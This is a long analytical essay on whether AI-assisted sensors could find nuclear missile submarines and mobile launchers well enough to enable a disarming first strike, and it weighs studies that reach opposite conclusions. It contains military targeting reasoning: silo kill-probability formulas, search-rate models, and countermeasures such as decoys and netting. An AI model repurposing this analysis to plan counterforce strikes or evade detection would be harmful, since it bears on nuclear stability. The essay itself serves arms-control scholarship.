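Quantum magnetometers measure magnetic fields through the behaviour of atoms or superconducting circuits, and can be extremely sensitive. But because of the cube law, an instrument ten times as sensitive can detect a submarine only about 2.15 times as far away (the cube root of ten). This calculation is central to *Assessing Quantum Magnetometry as an Emerging Detection Modality for Strategic Anti-Submarine Warfare*, Coy's (2025) undergraduate thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Coy adds that detection is often limited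 by the difficulty of telling a submarine from natural and man-made disturbances, rather than by sensitivity. He concludes that quantum magnetometry is unlikely to destabilise nuclear deterrence.

Some people claim that quantum instruments could detect a missile submarine from six kilometres, which is still a short distance in an ocean. Extending the range from one kilometre to six would require an instrument 216 times as sensitive and a way to remove disturbances too weak for the older instrument to detect.

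Machine learning might help with the disturbances. The US Navy has given the American company Charles River Analytics a contract worth nearly $1 million for a tool that uses machine learning to pick out submarines in magnetic data, though the contract shows only that the Navy is interested. *Quantum Sensing and the Future of Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the value of quantum sensors lies in combining them with acoustic, optical and other instruments and using machine learning to filter the result. This is more persuasive than the case for relying on a single sensor, because a trawler that sounds like a submarine probably won't also have a submarine's magnetic field. But combining sensors works only where their ranges overlap. A magnetometer can help confirm a contact that sonar has already found nearby, but it is no use for a first search of ten million square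 kilometres.

Gravity and electric fields are less promising ways to detect submarines. A submerged submarine weighs almost exactly as much as the water it displaces, so it barely changes the pull of gravity at a distance. Ships and aircraft map gravity at a resolution of one to ten kilometres, which is far too coarse to distinguish a submarine from a ridge on the seabed. The electric field around a hull fades into natural noise within tens of metres, so it is more useful for naval mines than for searches.

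### Radar and lasers from above

Radar can image the surface of the sea but not what lies beneath it. A moving submarine leaves a turbulent wake and creates waves between layers of water of different densities. Some of this disturbance may reach the surface far behind the boat and change the pattern of small waves there. Satellites with synthetic aperture radar, which combines echoes collected along the satellite's path into a sharp image, can record such patterns at night and through cloud.

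American and Soviet scientists worked hard from the 1970s on using radar to detect submarines' wakes, and Chinese researchers have since published simulations of the method. In one simulation from 2017, a submerged body's wake showed up in the radar image under suitable conditions. The chance of detecting it fell dramatically when the wind was strong or when the body moved slowly or at depth, as a missile submarine can choose to do. Stefanick finds no evidence that a radar satellite could detect a missile submarine on patrol with high probability and few false alarms, though he thinks the method might work against fast submarines in shallow water.

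AI could search far more radar images than human analysts can, and might learn to recognise faint patterns that they overlook. But it would need to learn from images confirmed to show traces of a submarine, and only a navy that knew where its own submarines had been could label those images. It would also have to distinguish these traces from ship wakes and natural underwater waves, which are common and can look similar.

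Lidar works like radar but uses laser light instead of radio waves. Blue-green light penetrates water best, and *Transparent Oceans?* (Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues, 2020) mentions a Chinese programme to locate submarines from satellites at depths of up to 500 metres. That goal is very ambitious, because light might dim by about 3 per cent per metre in clear ocean water. At that rate, the share of light that would survive the journey down and back is about one part in 400 for a depth of 100 metres, one part in 160,000 for 200 metres, and one part in ten trillion for 500 metres.

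A rough calculation shows how little light a satellite's laser would return from a submarine for software to analyse. Suppose the satellite is 500 kilometres up, with a one-joule laser and a one-square-metre telescope, and the hull reflects 5 per cent of the light. At best, about one photon per pulse would return from a submarine at 200 metres, and it would take tens of millions of pulses to get one photon back from 500 metres. An aircraft would do better because it is much closer to the water, but it would cover a far smaller area.

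Power needs and cloud also make it harder to detect submarines with a satellite laser. A satellite moves at about seven kilometres a second, so its laser would have to fire about 2,000 times a second to place three pulses on a submarine ten metres wide. At one joule a pulse, that is two kilowatts of laser light, a fifth of the power Stefanick gives as the starting point for laser weapons. Clouds block the beam, and they cover the Taiwan Strait between half and nearly four fifths of the time.

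### Turning telecoms cables into microphones

A fibre-optic cable on the seabed can also pick up sound. Engineers send laser pulses down the fibre, and tiny flaws in the glass scatter some of the light back. When a sound wave stretches or squeezes a section of fibre, the returning light changes slightly, and its time of arrival shows which section moved. One instrument on shore can therefore use 100 kilometres or so of ordinary cable as thousands of microphones. Researchers in Norway have recorded whales, ships and distant storms on about 120 kilometres of cable off Svalbard.

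This technique, called distributed acoustic sensing, suits AI well because it produces more data than people could listen to. A long row of sensors is also good at finding the direction of a sound. But it is still passive sonar, so the same equation applies. A telecoms cable is generally less sensitive than a purpose-built hydrophone, it responds poorly to sound from some directions, and its route was chosen for communications. The 100 kilometres is a length of cable, and the distance at which that cable could detect a quiet submarine might be very short. The method also becomes harder to use further from shore, because the amplifiers in long ocean cables usually block the faint returning light.

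### Two studies that disagree

In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, published in International Security, Sanchez (2026) asks whether any of the technologies discussed on both sides of this debate could expose missile submarines to a disarming strike. He examines quantum sensors, AI, sensors in space and advanced acoustics, and finds that only the use of AI to process passive sonar signals improves detection at all. He calls this advance "evolutionary rather than revolutionary" and thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely to appear in the coming decades.

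The physics mostly supports him. Passive sonar is the only sensor on his list whose signal can carry for tens of kilometres, which gives software something to analyse at that range. The signals that magnetometers and lidar depend on become too weak to detect at shorter distances.

Six years earlier, Bradbury and colleagues, most of them at the Australian National University, had reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They judged that the oceans were likely to become "transparent" by the 2050s, meaning that sensors would cover them finely enough to detect large unusual objects such as submarines. They pictured sensors on satellites, aircraft, ships, underwater drones and the seabed, with computers combining the data as it arrived.

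They reached their conclusion through expert judgement. At a two-day workshop in 2019, specialists chose ten issues that would affect the answer, including batteries, underwater communication, new sensors and submarines' own means of avoiding detection. They gave each possible outcome a starting probability of 50 per cent and judged how strongly success in one area would promote success in another, generally at 75 or 90 per cent. They then added opinions drawn from 16 publications and weighted for reliability, and combined all these inputs using Intelfuze, a program for intelligence analysts.

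| Assumptions | Probability that the oceans become transparent |
|---|---|
| All issues included | 80% |
| No advantage from geography | 71% |
| No progress in avoiding detection | 88% |
| Neither | 83% |

The two studies differ partly because the Australian one is about detection and Sanchez's is about deterrence. A navy might be able to detect many submarines and still fall well short of a disarming strike, so both studies could be right.

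They also treat the future differently. Sanchez considers technologies that people have already proposed. Bradbury and colleagues deliberately used broad areas of science, because they think nobody can predict discoveries in detail more than about a decade ahead. They cite lasers and the gene-editing tool CRISPR as discoveries that no forecast would have included. Their point is reasonable, and a survey of known sensors can't account for such surprises. This matters because the next generation of missile submarines will still be at sea in the 2050s.

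But the 80 per cent depends on what the group put into the program, and those inputs heavily favour detection. The group took 26 opinions from its sources about progress that would help detect submarines. It rated 23 of them "very likely" and none below 65 per cent. It included only two opinions that submarines will stay hidden, both rated at 75 per cent. A single think-tank report from 2015 supplied eight of the study's 29 opinions and is the only source for the forecast for batteries.

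Some of the evidence also has little to do with submarines. The group judged it very likely that new sensors would be able to detect the next generation of quiet submarines, but one of the papers behind that judgement is about finding sharks from the DNA they leave in the water. It gives no reason to think that a submarine sheds anything a distant sensor could find before it disperses.

The model's structure also matters, because it treats progress in each area as making transparency more likely, whereas a working mesh would need sensors, drones, batteries, communications, models of the ocean and the ability to join them together, all at once. If each of the six had an independent 90 per cent chance of being achieved, the chance of getting them all would be only 53 per cent. Fast progress in computing would raise that figure by helping several of them at once.

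Other writers expect submarines to become easy to detect much sooner. An article from City St George's, a university in London, suggests that by the 2030s AI could be directing whole networks of drones and sensors and predicting where submarines will go. Asia Times reports Chinese claims that an AI system of this kind could cut a submarine's chance of survival to 5 per cent. It also cites two analysts at the Royal United Services Institute in London, who caution that such a system would need several connected layers of sensors and presumably a great deal of data on its target submarines. AI direction would help a navy use its existing sensors better, but it would not increase their range.

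People have long expected submarines to become easier to detect. Sebastian Brixey-Williams, in The Strategist's *Prospects for game-changers in submarine-detection technology*, describes fits of "transparent oceans anxiety" in the 1970s and 1980s, and calls the worry persistent and "partially unfalsifiable". Past false alarms do not prove that the next alarm will be false, and a wrong answer would still be expensive. When Cote (2019), in *Invisible nuclear-armed submarines, or transparent oceans?*, called doubts about the new Columbia-class missile submarines worth raising, the United States expected them to cost about $128 billion.

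For today's sensors, Sanchez has the better case. His conclusion fits their known ranges, while the Australian figure mostly reflects a group of experts' general optimism about technology. Neither study is much help in predicting sensors that nobody has thought of yet. Public research can also miss classified work, although no navy can change how fast light fades in water.

An incremental improvement in detection would not affect every navy equally, however. Sanchez's reassurance applies to submarine forces that are survivable now, and some submarines are noisier than others. A gain in decibels multiplies the detection range, so it adds the most distance against noisy submarines, which can already be detected from farther away. Doubling the range adds one kilometre against a quiet submarine detectable at one kilometre, and 30 against a loud one detectable at 30. In 2009 the US Office of Naval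 Intelligence judged China's Type 094 missile submarines easier to detect than Russia's Akula attack submarines, which date from the Cold War. Later versions are probably quieter, and a retired American naval intelligence officer told Congress in 2018 that the US Navy could not count on finding them once a crisis had begun. Even so, a modest improvement in sonar would worry China more than the United States.

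## From detecting one submarine to destroying a whole fleet

Better sonar helps a navy detect a submarine. To sink it, the navy must also identify the sound, locate the submarine, track it and get a weapon close enough. A disarming strike requires doing all of this against every missile submarine at sea at nearly the same moment.

### From a sound to a sinking

Detection means deciding that a signal is more than background noise, while identification means deciding what made it. A missile submarine can sound much like an attack submarine or a decoy, and an attacker that fires at a decoy reveals its plan without sinking a submarine.

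Localisation means finding a submarine's position accurately enough to aim a weapon at it. Passive sonar mostly gives a direction, so the searching crew has to take bearings from several places. The position also goes out of date quickly. After an hour, a submarine moving at 10 kilometres an hour could be anywhere in a circle of about 310 square kilometres. After a day, the circle covers about 180,000 square kilometres, which is larger than England.

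Continuous tracking uses fresh contacts to keep the circle of possible positions small. Each time, the tracker must decide whether the new contact is the same submarine, and a mistake may send it after a fishing boat. The tracker must also go unnoticed, perhaps for months, because a captain who knows the submarine is being followed can try to escape or call for help.

To destroy a submarine, an attacker needs a weapon that reaches it before it can fire its missiles. An attack submarine a few kilometres behind can hit it with a torpedo in minutes. An attacker that relies on distant sensors may have to use a missile from another continent, which takes about half an hour, and by then the target could have moved five kilometres.

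Stefanick thinks one shortcut, attaching a beacon to the hull in port to report the submarine's position, is very unlikely to work. The owner can also pick up any signal strong enough for the attacker to detect from far away, and navies can send underwater robots to inspect a hull before it sails.

The attacks have to happen at the same time because a government that learns it has lost one submarine may order the others to fire. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment compared the task to finding every needle in a haystack at once "with zero margin for error". A navy can rehearse parts of such an attack, for instance by trailing a rival's submarine and lining up a torpedo shot without firing, but it cannot rehearse sinking the whole fleet.

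### The odds of sinking ten submarines

The United States has eight to ten missile submarines on patrol at any time, according to the Arms Control Association. If ten are on patrol and an attacker has probability p of destroying each one, independently of the others, the probability of destroying all ten is p¹⁰.

| Chance of destroying each submarine | Chance of destroying all ten | Chance that at least one survives |
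|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 65% |
| 95% | 60% | 40% |
| 99% | 90% | 10% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 1% |

The figures in the left-hand column are harder to achieve than they look, because each one combines all five steps. If detection, identification, localisation, tracking and destruction each work 95 per cent of the time, the attacker has a 77 per cent chance of destroying a given submarine and about an 8 per cent chance of destroying all ten.

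Even one surviving submarine matters a great deal. Winter-Levy said that a submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, but an American boat today can carry at most 160. Each of its 20 missiles can hold up to eight warheads, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, and the usual load averages about 90 warheads per boat. The figure of 200 may date from when each boat had 24 missiles and could carry 192 warheads. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* attributes the drop to 20 missiles to New START, which has now expired, so the Navy could in principle return to 24. Winter-Levy's argument holds even with the lower figures, because an attacker with a 99 per cent chance of destroying each boat would still run a one-in-ten risk of leaving about 90 warheads or more at sea.

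An attacker has a better chance of destroying a whole fleet when the fleet is small. Britain has one submarine on patrol, so an attacker with a 95 per cent chance of destroying any given submarine would have the same chance of destroying Britain's entire patrolling force.

### One breakthrough or one countermeasure

These odds are correct only if the ten hunts are independent, which they probably would not be. Submarines of the same class have the same machinery and their captains learn the same habits, so a single discovery, such as a faint tone that every boat makes or a stolen patrol plan, could expose them all. In the extreme case, where either all the boats are sunk or none are, the chance of sinking all ten is 95 per cent, the same as the chance of sinking one.

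A single countermeasure can also save a whole class of submarines. The IUSS-CAESAR Alumni Association's *SOSUS Contribution to the Economic Collapse of the Soviet Union*, by veterans of the American seabed listening network, reports that Soviet designers responded to the network by making the Delta IV missile submarine a third as noisy as the Delta III. The quieting measures were enormously expensive, but every boat built to the new design benefited from them.

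Suppose an attacker has a method that destroys each submarine 99 per cent of the time, but there is a 10 per cent chance that the defender has found a countermeasure that makes it useless. The attacker then has about an 81 per cent chance of destroying all ten submarines, and there is a 10 per cent chance that all ten survive, carrying some 900 warheads. Even if the method never missed without a countermeasure, the chance of destroying all ten would rise to only 90 per cent.

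So the chance that the other side has prepared a surprise limits how confident an attacker can be, however good its sensors are. Peacetime trials would reveal little about that chance, because a sensible defender hides its best countermeasures until a war. An AI system could estimate the position of every submarine very accurately and still have little basis for estimating the chance of a surprise.

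### Open ocean and defended home waters

American missile submarines patrol alone in the Atlantic and Pacific. They have direct access to tens of millions of square kilometres of water, which makes even the first step, detection, impractical. Russia and China are in a worse position because their submarines have generally been noisier, their bases are close to American allies, and some of their routes to the open ocean pass through straits where those allies have sensors.

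Stefanick expects Russia and China to keep most of their missile submarines in "bastions", areas of sea near home that they protect with ships, aircraft, mines and sensors. Russia's are probably in the Barents and Kara Seas and the Sea of Okhotsk, and China's in the South China Sea, the Yellow Sea and nearby waters. Each country's bastions cover about three million square kilometres.

To show how long a search would take, he imagines ten American attack submarines looking for five missile submarines in one of these areas. His assumptions favour the hunters. They know which fifth of the area each target is in, they detect anything within 10 kilometres, they never have a false alarm, and nobody interferes with them.

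A hunter moving at 10 kilometres an hour sweeps a strip 20 kilometres wide, so it covers 200 square kilometres an hour. Two hunters need 62.5 days to cover one target's 600,000 square kilometres. If the target stayed still, they would certainly find it in that time. But it moves, and may wander into water they have already searched, so the chance of having found it after t days is roughly

1 − e^(−t/62.5).

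The first row below applies this formula to Stefanick's example, and the results agree with his rounded figures of about 10 per cent and 77 per cent. The other rows change one assumption at a time.

| Assumptions | All five found within 60 days | All five found within 180 days |
|---|---|---|
| Stefanick's example | 9% | 75% |
| Hunters detect targets twice as far away | 45% | 98% |
| Hunters spend half their time on decoys | 1% | 26% |
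| The area is ten times as large | Almost zero | 0.1% |

The second row is the worrying one, because an incremental gain in sonar, of the kind Sanchez expects from AI, could double the detection range and make the 60-day search five times as likely to succeed. The same gain would achieve very little against American submarines, because their patrol areas are much larger.

Finding all five submarines at some point during 180 days is also easier than having all five in range of a weapon on the same day. The hunters would have to keep tracking the first submarine they found, possibly for months, while looking for the last. The example therefore fits a long war better than a surprise attack. But nobody can predict how a long war will unfold, so Stefanick thinks the most plausible option even then is to trail the submarines continuously, starting in peacetime.

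### Why the protector usually gains more

The hunters in Stefanick's example met no resistance. In a real bastion, the defender would search for the hunters while they searched for missile submarines, and each side's chance of success would grow with time. If the defender finds hunters at three times the rate at which they find missile submarines, it will make the first discovery three times out of four, and it can raise those odds by adding sensors.

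A vessel trailing a missile submarine also risks being detected. The submarine can take a route that brings its follower within range of friendly sensors, a practice that Cold War analysts called "delousing". Its captain can do this without knowing whether anyone is following.

Most new technology is easier to use close to home. Hunters in a bastion must rely on passive sonar because a pulse of active sonar would give them away. The defender can use active sonar freely, run power and data cables from the shore, and cover the area with aircraft. It can also record its own waters all year to train AI. In 2017 Chinese state media reported plans to spend about $300 million over five years on underwater surveillance in the South and East China Seas. Russia has been developing a seabed system called Harmony, with a control centre on the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya.

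Decoys are cheap, and a loudspeaker playing a recording of a submarine may be enough. This is particularly true in shallow water, where distance removes the high frequencies that would help a listener tell the recording from a real submarine. If a hunter meets a decoy after every five hours of searching and takes five hours to dismiss it, the hunter spends half its time on decoys, which would exactly cancel the benefit of doubling its detection range. Decoys that are rare or easy to dismiss have little effect.

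Jamming disrupts the sensors or the links between them. Noise can drown out the sounds hydrophones pick up, and so little of a satellite's laser light returns from deep water that a weak lamp at the surface could overwhelm the detector. Creating false targets for radar satellites is harder, because the jammer has to know the satellite's position very precisely. Someone can also cut a cable. AI may produce more convincing false signals, but Stefanick expects only an incremental improvement, since a plain recording already works.

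The ships and aircraft that guard a bastion cannot fight elsewhere, and the submarines inside have far less room to hide than American submarines do. The protection also depends on controlling the air and the sea surface. If China lost its coastal radars and air defences early in a war, American aircraft and drones could join the search, and staying in the bastion might endanger the submarines instead of protecting them.

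### What American submarines managed in the Cold War

The best evidence against this reassurance is that the United States once did much of what the sceptics call impractical. In *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, Long and Green (2015) argue that American efforts to track Soviet submarines and mobile missiles achieved "important and under-appreciated success", and that second-strike forces have been far more vulnerable than most analysts admit. In *Article Review 41*, Ross (2015) praises their research, which covers seabed hydrophones, towed arrays and intercepted signals, but expects opponents to object that they often use words such as "likely" and "could have" to describe what American intelligence could do.

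Other accounts make stronger claims. The blog post *Shadowing Soviet subs during the cold war* (2015) says that when the Yankee class was the best the Soviet Union had, American submarines trailed nearly every Yankee that came within range of the United States, closely enough to sink it before it fired. Stefanick quotes Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the Pacific Fleet, who recalled that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were".

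The US Navy kept hunting Soviet missile submarines after the Soviet Union moved them into bastions. *The Naval Intelligence Underpinnings of Reagan's Maritime Strategy* (Ford and Rosenberg, 2005) describes how spies and intercepted signals helped convince American admirals in the late 1970s that the Soviet fleet's main job in a war would be to guard those waters. The US Navy then planned to enter the bastions during a conventional war and sink as many missile submarines as it could. Its submarines reportedly carried out mock sinkings of Soviet boats under the polar ice.

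This history shows that one navy can follow many of another's missile submarines for years, largely in secret. The Yankees were all fairly noisy, so it also shows how a shared weakness can expose a whole class. The Americans managed this without modern AI. Their success came partly from human sources and intercepted messages, so a future attacker might learn more from the other side's communications than from the sea. Winter-Levy mentions that AI might break into the systems a state uses to track its own submarines. That would be less useful against a boat that stays silent on patrol and chooses its own course.

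It does not show that the United States could have disarmed the Soviet Union. No president ordered such an attack, so nobody knows how many torpedoes would have hit. Sinking every submarine would still have left the Soviet missiles on land. The navy's plan to sink submarines one after another in a long war would have worked only if Soviet leaders had accepted the losses without firing their missiles.

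Much of the testimony also comes from people who ran the programme, and the navy had a reason to exaggerate, because the strategy was partly meant to persuade Soviet commanders that they would lose. Ford and Rosenberg accept that it may have been essentially a bluff. Jeremiah's position makes his recollection hard to dismiss, but it is one officer's judgement of an attack that never happened.

According to the blog post, the trailing relied on Soviet submarines staying relatively noisy, the Soviets not realising how often the Americans followed them, and Soviet boats continuing to patrol in open seas. None of these conditions lasted. Later classes were quieter, the CIA found in the 1970s that the Soviet navy knew of American proposals to trail missile submarines, and the boats moved into bastions. The Submarine Force Museum's *Cold War Cat and Mouse Part III* explains that Arctic ice made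 hunting harder still, because its noise interfered with passive sonar and its acoustics confused homing torpedoes.

Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain its old advantage over Russia or China. A submarine following another has to manoeuvre around it to work out its distance from bearings alone, which generally means going faster and making more noise. American crews could do this when their boats were much quieter than the ones they followed, but it is unreliable when the target is about as quiet as the follower.

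Ford and Rosenberg also report that Western missile submarines were "essentially immune" to Soviet attack in the same years. Soviet boats heading for the Atlantic had to pass through the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, while American boats sailed straight into the open ocean. Evidence about one country's submarines may therefore reveal little about another's.

### China's sensor network

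China is building its own network. In *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent*, Graham and Singer describe five layers of sensors, from the seabed to space, that would track submarines across the western Pacific. In August 2025 Chinese and Russian forces practised hunting submarines together near Vladivostok and shared tracks and ocean data in real time. Graham and Singer see the exercise as an early demonstration of an automated system that China plans to extend to several seas and oceans.

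Sharing tracks quickly is useful, but someone has to detect the submarine first, and the exercise took place close to the Russian coast. Chinese state media's promise to leave submarines nowhere to hide is weak evidence that the network can do it. Stefanick's analysis suggests that such a network would mainly threaten American attack submarines near China, including any hunting Chinese missile submarines. American missile submarines have little need to go there, because their missiles could reach Beijing from the coast of Washington State.

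The network could still change the nuclear balance by making China's own submarines safer. If China extended it across the Pacific, the sensors, relay stations and repair ships would be hard to conceal, and the United States would probably have years to respond.

### Drones that follow submarines

The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* warns that thousands of underwater drones could one day make American missile submarines vulnerable. A drone that could follow a submarine for a whole patrol would solve the problem of continuous tracking without risking a crew.

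Energy is the main obstacle to trailing a submarine with drones. Stefanick cites a Chinese study of a large drone with an improved power system, which could travel 2,780 kilometres at 9.3 kilometres an hour, or for about 12 days. A missile submarine patrols for months. At 19 kilometres an hour the drone would last about 30 hours, so a submarine that sped up for two days could leave it behind. A group of drones together would not help much, because they would all run out of power at about the same time.

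Fresh drones would therefore have to be waiting wherever the submarine went. Stefanick assumes that a drone can call for a replacement up to 10 kilometres away, so each 10-by-10-kilometre square would need one. Covering 10 million square kilometres would take about 100,000 drones, plus others in transit or under repair.

That figure depends heavily on how far the drones can signal. About 11,000 drones would be enough with a range of 30 kilometres, and only 1,000 with a range of 100 kilometres. But longer-range signals have to be louder, and Stefanick doubts that even a 10-kilometre signal could be covert. His calculation is a good argument against this relay, though it does not rule out every other design. A small nuclear reactor would solve the energy problem, but the drone would then have to be quieted like a submarine and would cost nearly as much as one.

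An attacker could use far fewer drones by waiting outside the enemy's ports, but the defender can concentrate its patrols there. Drones generally suit the defender better, because near home they can recharge at docking stations and do not have to be quiet. Russia's Surrogat drone has an advertised range of about 1,400 kilometres and can imitate a submarine to lay a false trail, though outsiders do not know how well it works.

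### The next 20 years

Stefanick judges that missile submarines are likely to remain reliable for retaliation "over the next 20 years and beyond". He is most confident about American boats, which he considers essentially invulnerable at sea. The safety of Chinese and Russian boats depends more on how many attack submarines the United States commits to following them early in a crisis. The United States had 96 attack submarines in 1985 and 50 in 2022. Assigning ten to follow each country's boats, as in his example, would take two fifths of the 2022 force at a time when others might be urgently needed elsewhere, such as in a war over Taiwan.

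His case is strong for the open ocean, where the size of the search area protects submarines even if sensors improve a lot. It is weaker for the bastions, because he assumes that both sides' sensors and data processing will improve at roughly the same pace. A defender that fell far behind would have the worse sensors even in its own waters, and might not know that its decoys had stopped working.

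Stefanick does not assess Britain or France. Britain's submarines are quiet and can reach the open Atlantic, but an attacker would have to follow only one of them, starting from a known base. Keeping pursuers away from that base may matter more for Britain than any change in mid-ocean sensors.

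## Mobile missiles, command networks and missile defence

An attacker that sank every submarine at sea would still face the missiles on land. It could try to destroy them, stop the order to fire from reaching them, or shoot them down after launch. AI might help with each. Searching is also easier on land than underwater, because light and radar pass more easily through air than through water.

### Silos and accurate missiles

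Missile silos don't move, so an attacker doesn't need AI to find them. For most of the Cold War, they were hard to destroy because missiles were too inaccurate. Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, argue that better guidance has removed most of this protection. They estimate that in 1985 a warhead from an American land-based missile had a 54 per cent chance of destroying a typical hardened silo, and one from a submarine had a 9 per cent chance. By 2017, they estimate, the chances had risen to 74 and 80 per cent respectively.

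Analysts work out such figures with a standard formula:

chance of destruction = R × (1 − 0.5^((L/CEP)²))

R is the share of missiles that work, L is the distance within which the explosion destroys the silo, and CEP (circular error probable) is the distance from the aim point within which half the warheads land. For the land-based missile, CEP fell from 183 metres to 120, which raised L/CEP from about 1.27 to 1.94. If 80 per cent of missiles work, the formula gives 54 per cent for the old missile and 74 per cent for the new one. A new missile that works destroys the silo 93 per cent of the time, so most of its failures are breakdowns. The Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a summary by the same two authors, gives about 90 per cent for the submarine warhead instead of 80, probably because it uses a higher value of R.

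An attacker can also aim two warheads at each silo. Press estimates in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* that two land-based warheads had about a 79 per cent chance of destroying a silo in 1985 and have about a 96 per cent chance today. Out of 200 silos, about 42 would have survived in 1985 and about 8 would survive today. In Lieber and Press's model, an attacker that used its best submarine missiles and quickly replaced any that failed during launch could expect to destroy all 200.

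Lieber and Press acknowledge that launch on warning could change this result, and say their figures are better evidence of a trend than of any one arsenal's weakness. But a government that doubts its silos would survive an attack has to be ready to fire early or hide some of its missiles. As missiles become more accurate, it therefore matters more whether AI can find the hidden ones.

### How quickly a launcher can disappear

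The Soviet Union began fielding road-mobile long-range missiles in 1976. According to the Russian International Affairs Council, the Soviets wanted to force an attacker to use far more warheads, and Russia's forests helped by hiding the launchers and absorbing some of the blast.

Winter-Levy explained on 80,000 Hours that most public models have the attacker bombard the whole area where a launcher might be. A launcher that can drive in any direction at speed v could, after time t, be anywhere within a distance vt of where the attacker last saw it. If each warhead destroys launchers within a distance r, covering that area takes at least (vt/r)² warheads. The table uses an illustrative speed of 40 kilometres an hour and an illustrative destructive radius of four kilometres.

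| Situation | Distance the launcher may have moved | Warheads per real launcher |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts take an hour to spot it, and the missile flies for 30 minutes | 60 km | 225 |
| AI spots it at once, and the missile flies for 30 minutes | 20 km | 25 |
| The same, but the launcher drives twice as fast | 40 km | 100 |
| The same as the second row, but with three convincing decoys per launcher | 20 km | 100 |
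| AI spots it at once, and a missile from nearby flies for 10 minutes | 7 km | 3 |

Destroying China's 28 DF-41 mobile launchers would take 6,300 warheads at 225 per launcher, far more than the whole American stockpile, or 700 at 25 per launcher, about a fifth of the stockpile. In practice, launchers this heavy have to stay mostly on roads, which helps the attacker, but some warheads would be wasted where explosions overlap.

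AI removes the hour of analysis but not the missile's flight time. An attacker could get around that delay by sending the missile new directions in flight, but Press writes that American nuclear weapons generally don't rely on outside signals, partly because an enemy might tamper with those signals. One expert told him that if enemy weapons accepted such updates, "we'd be in there in a minute". An armed aircraft overhead could strike sooner if it survived the air defences.

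### What the sensors can see

AI already recognises images well. Winter-Levy thinks the United States probably collects more data from satellites, aircraft and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. Developers can also train models on pictures of the launchers that China parades through Beijing. Press says AI is already helping analysts sort intelligence and pick out concealed and moving targets. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) reports that the United States, China and Russia are all sharply increasing their spending on the search for mobile missiles.

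In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. To show how much sensors have improved since then, Lieber and Press modelled a search for North Korean launchers. They mapped the country's roads and calculated which stretches the mountains would hide from a sensor.

Newer processing lets radar satellites detect moving vehicles across a strip about 150 kilometres wide. If the United States and its allies shared their 20 military and intelligence radar satellites, useful passes would be as little as 24 minutes apart. A launcher could hide during each pass, but its crew would need to know the satellites' orbits precisely and have shelters close together.

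Drones could fill some of the gaps. Four of them circling 80 kilometres outside North Korea could watch 54 per cent of its roads. Four stealthy drones inside the country could get into position within five minutes to identify a suspicious vehicle on 84 per cent of the roads. Together, the two groups would cover 97 per cent.

These figures are percentages of road, not the chance of finding a launcher. A radar satellite can show that a moving vehicle is about the size of a truck, but this does not distinguish a launcher from North Korea's many trucks. The inner drones also need other sensors to direct their search, and they must get past air defences. Lieber and Press recognise these limits and argue that each type of sensor compensates for another's weaknesses.

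North Korea is also an easy case because it is small and has long coastlines. China is about 80 times as large and Russia about 140 times, so aircraft that stayed outside either country would see little of the interior. Both have better air defences, and weapons that could attack the satellites.

### Netting, decoys and MacDonald's satellites

Thomas MacDonald's doctoral thesis, *Hide and Seek*, tested the idea on larger opponents. He simulated fleets of radar satellites, modelled the attacker's uncertainty about each launcher's position, and worked out how many warheads the attacker would need to cover the possible locations. He found that tracking launchers would take 50 or more satellites and cost a few hundred billion dollars, and that cheap countermeasures, some already available, would defeat the system. He concluded that current or planned radar satellites were unlikely to upset the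 nuclear balance.

Most of these countermeasures are simple. Lalwani, Winter-Levy's co-author, mentions netting over roads, which hides launchers from satellites whether they are moving or parked. Netting can also cover empty road, so each extra kilometre adds to the area an attacker must watch or strike. A decoy only has to look and behave like a launcher from above. Real launchers can hide in tunnels and under bridges, or move in short bursts between shelters. In a crisis, a state could also attack the satellites to open gaps in their coverage, though its rival might take this as the start of a war.

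AI could learn to notice a decoy that is too cold or a truck that never refuels. Press accepts that people could fool early recognition software but expects the software to improve as it trains on more data. But the country that owns the missiles controls much of that data. It can show one version of a launcher in a parade and use another in a war, or run decoys along its exercise routes for years so that the software learns to treat them as real.

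Lieber and Press still expect the hunters to have the advantage. Hunters are usually richer than the states they hunt, and the hiders have to defeat every sensor at once. Some countermeasures also create new weaknesses. If North Korean launchers avoid coastal roads, the search area shrinks, and if they keep radio silence, their orders become easier to cut off. *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021) similarly argues that sensors everywhere, combined with large-scale data analysis, are making all retaliatory forces vulnerable.

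MacDonald (2023) replies in *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* that earlier studies assume launcher crews will behave carelessly. He argues that mobile missiles can easily survive today with simple changes in how they operate, and that newer countermeasures could protect them into the near future.

Lieber and Press seem right about a small state facing a much richer enemy, because such a state has few roads and could lose control of its airspace. MacDonald's argument is stronger for Russia and China, where the search area is huge and netting can hinder a system costing a few hundred billion dollars. His conclusion depends on the crews using the countermeasures and on satellites remaining expensive.

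The dispute also matters only after the launchers leave their garrisons. The blogger pimpale points out in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that Russia and China keep their launchers garrisoned in peacetime, when an attacker could hit them without having to track them. A surprise attack would therefore depend less on image recognition than on hiding its preparations, since a few hours' warning would let many launchers scatter.

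### What a command network consists of

Missiles that survive an attack are useless unless their crews receive an order to fire. According to Lalwani, the American command network has more than 150 separate systems. They include infrared satellites that detect the heat of a launch, radars that track incoming missiles, detectors for nuclear explosions, fixed and mobile command centres, and communications links on the ground and in space.

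AI could help an attacker find some of a command network's physical parts, such as command posts on trucks or aircraft. The Nautilus Institute's *NC3 and Crisis Instability* argues that better accuracy and sensing have reduced the survivability of command systems in particular. Winter-Levy agrees that many parts are vulnerable but notes that some bunkers are about 700 metres underground, where even a direct nuclear hit would probably not destroy them. Locating such a bunker more precisely would not help an attacker. However, its antennas and cables are easier to damage, and a leader inside cannot send orders without them.

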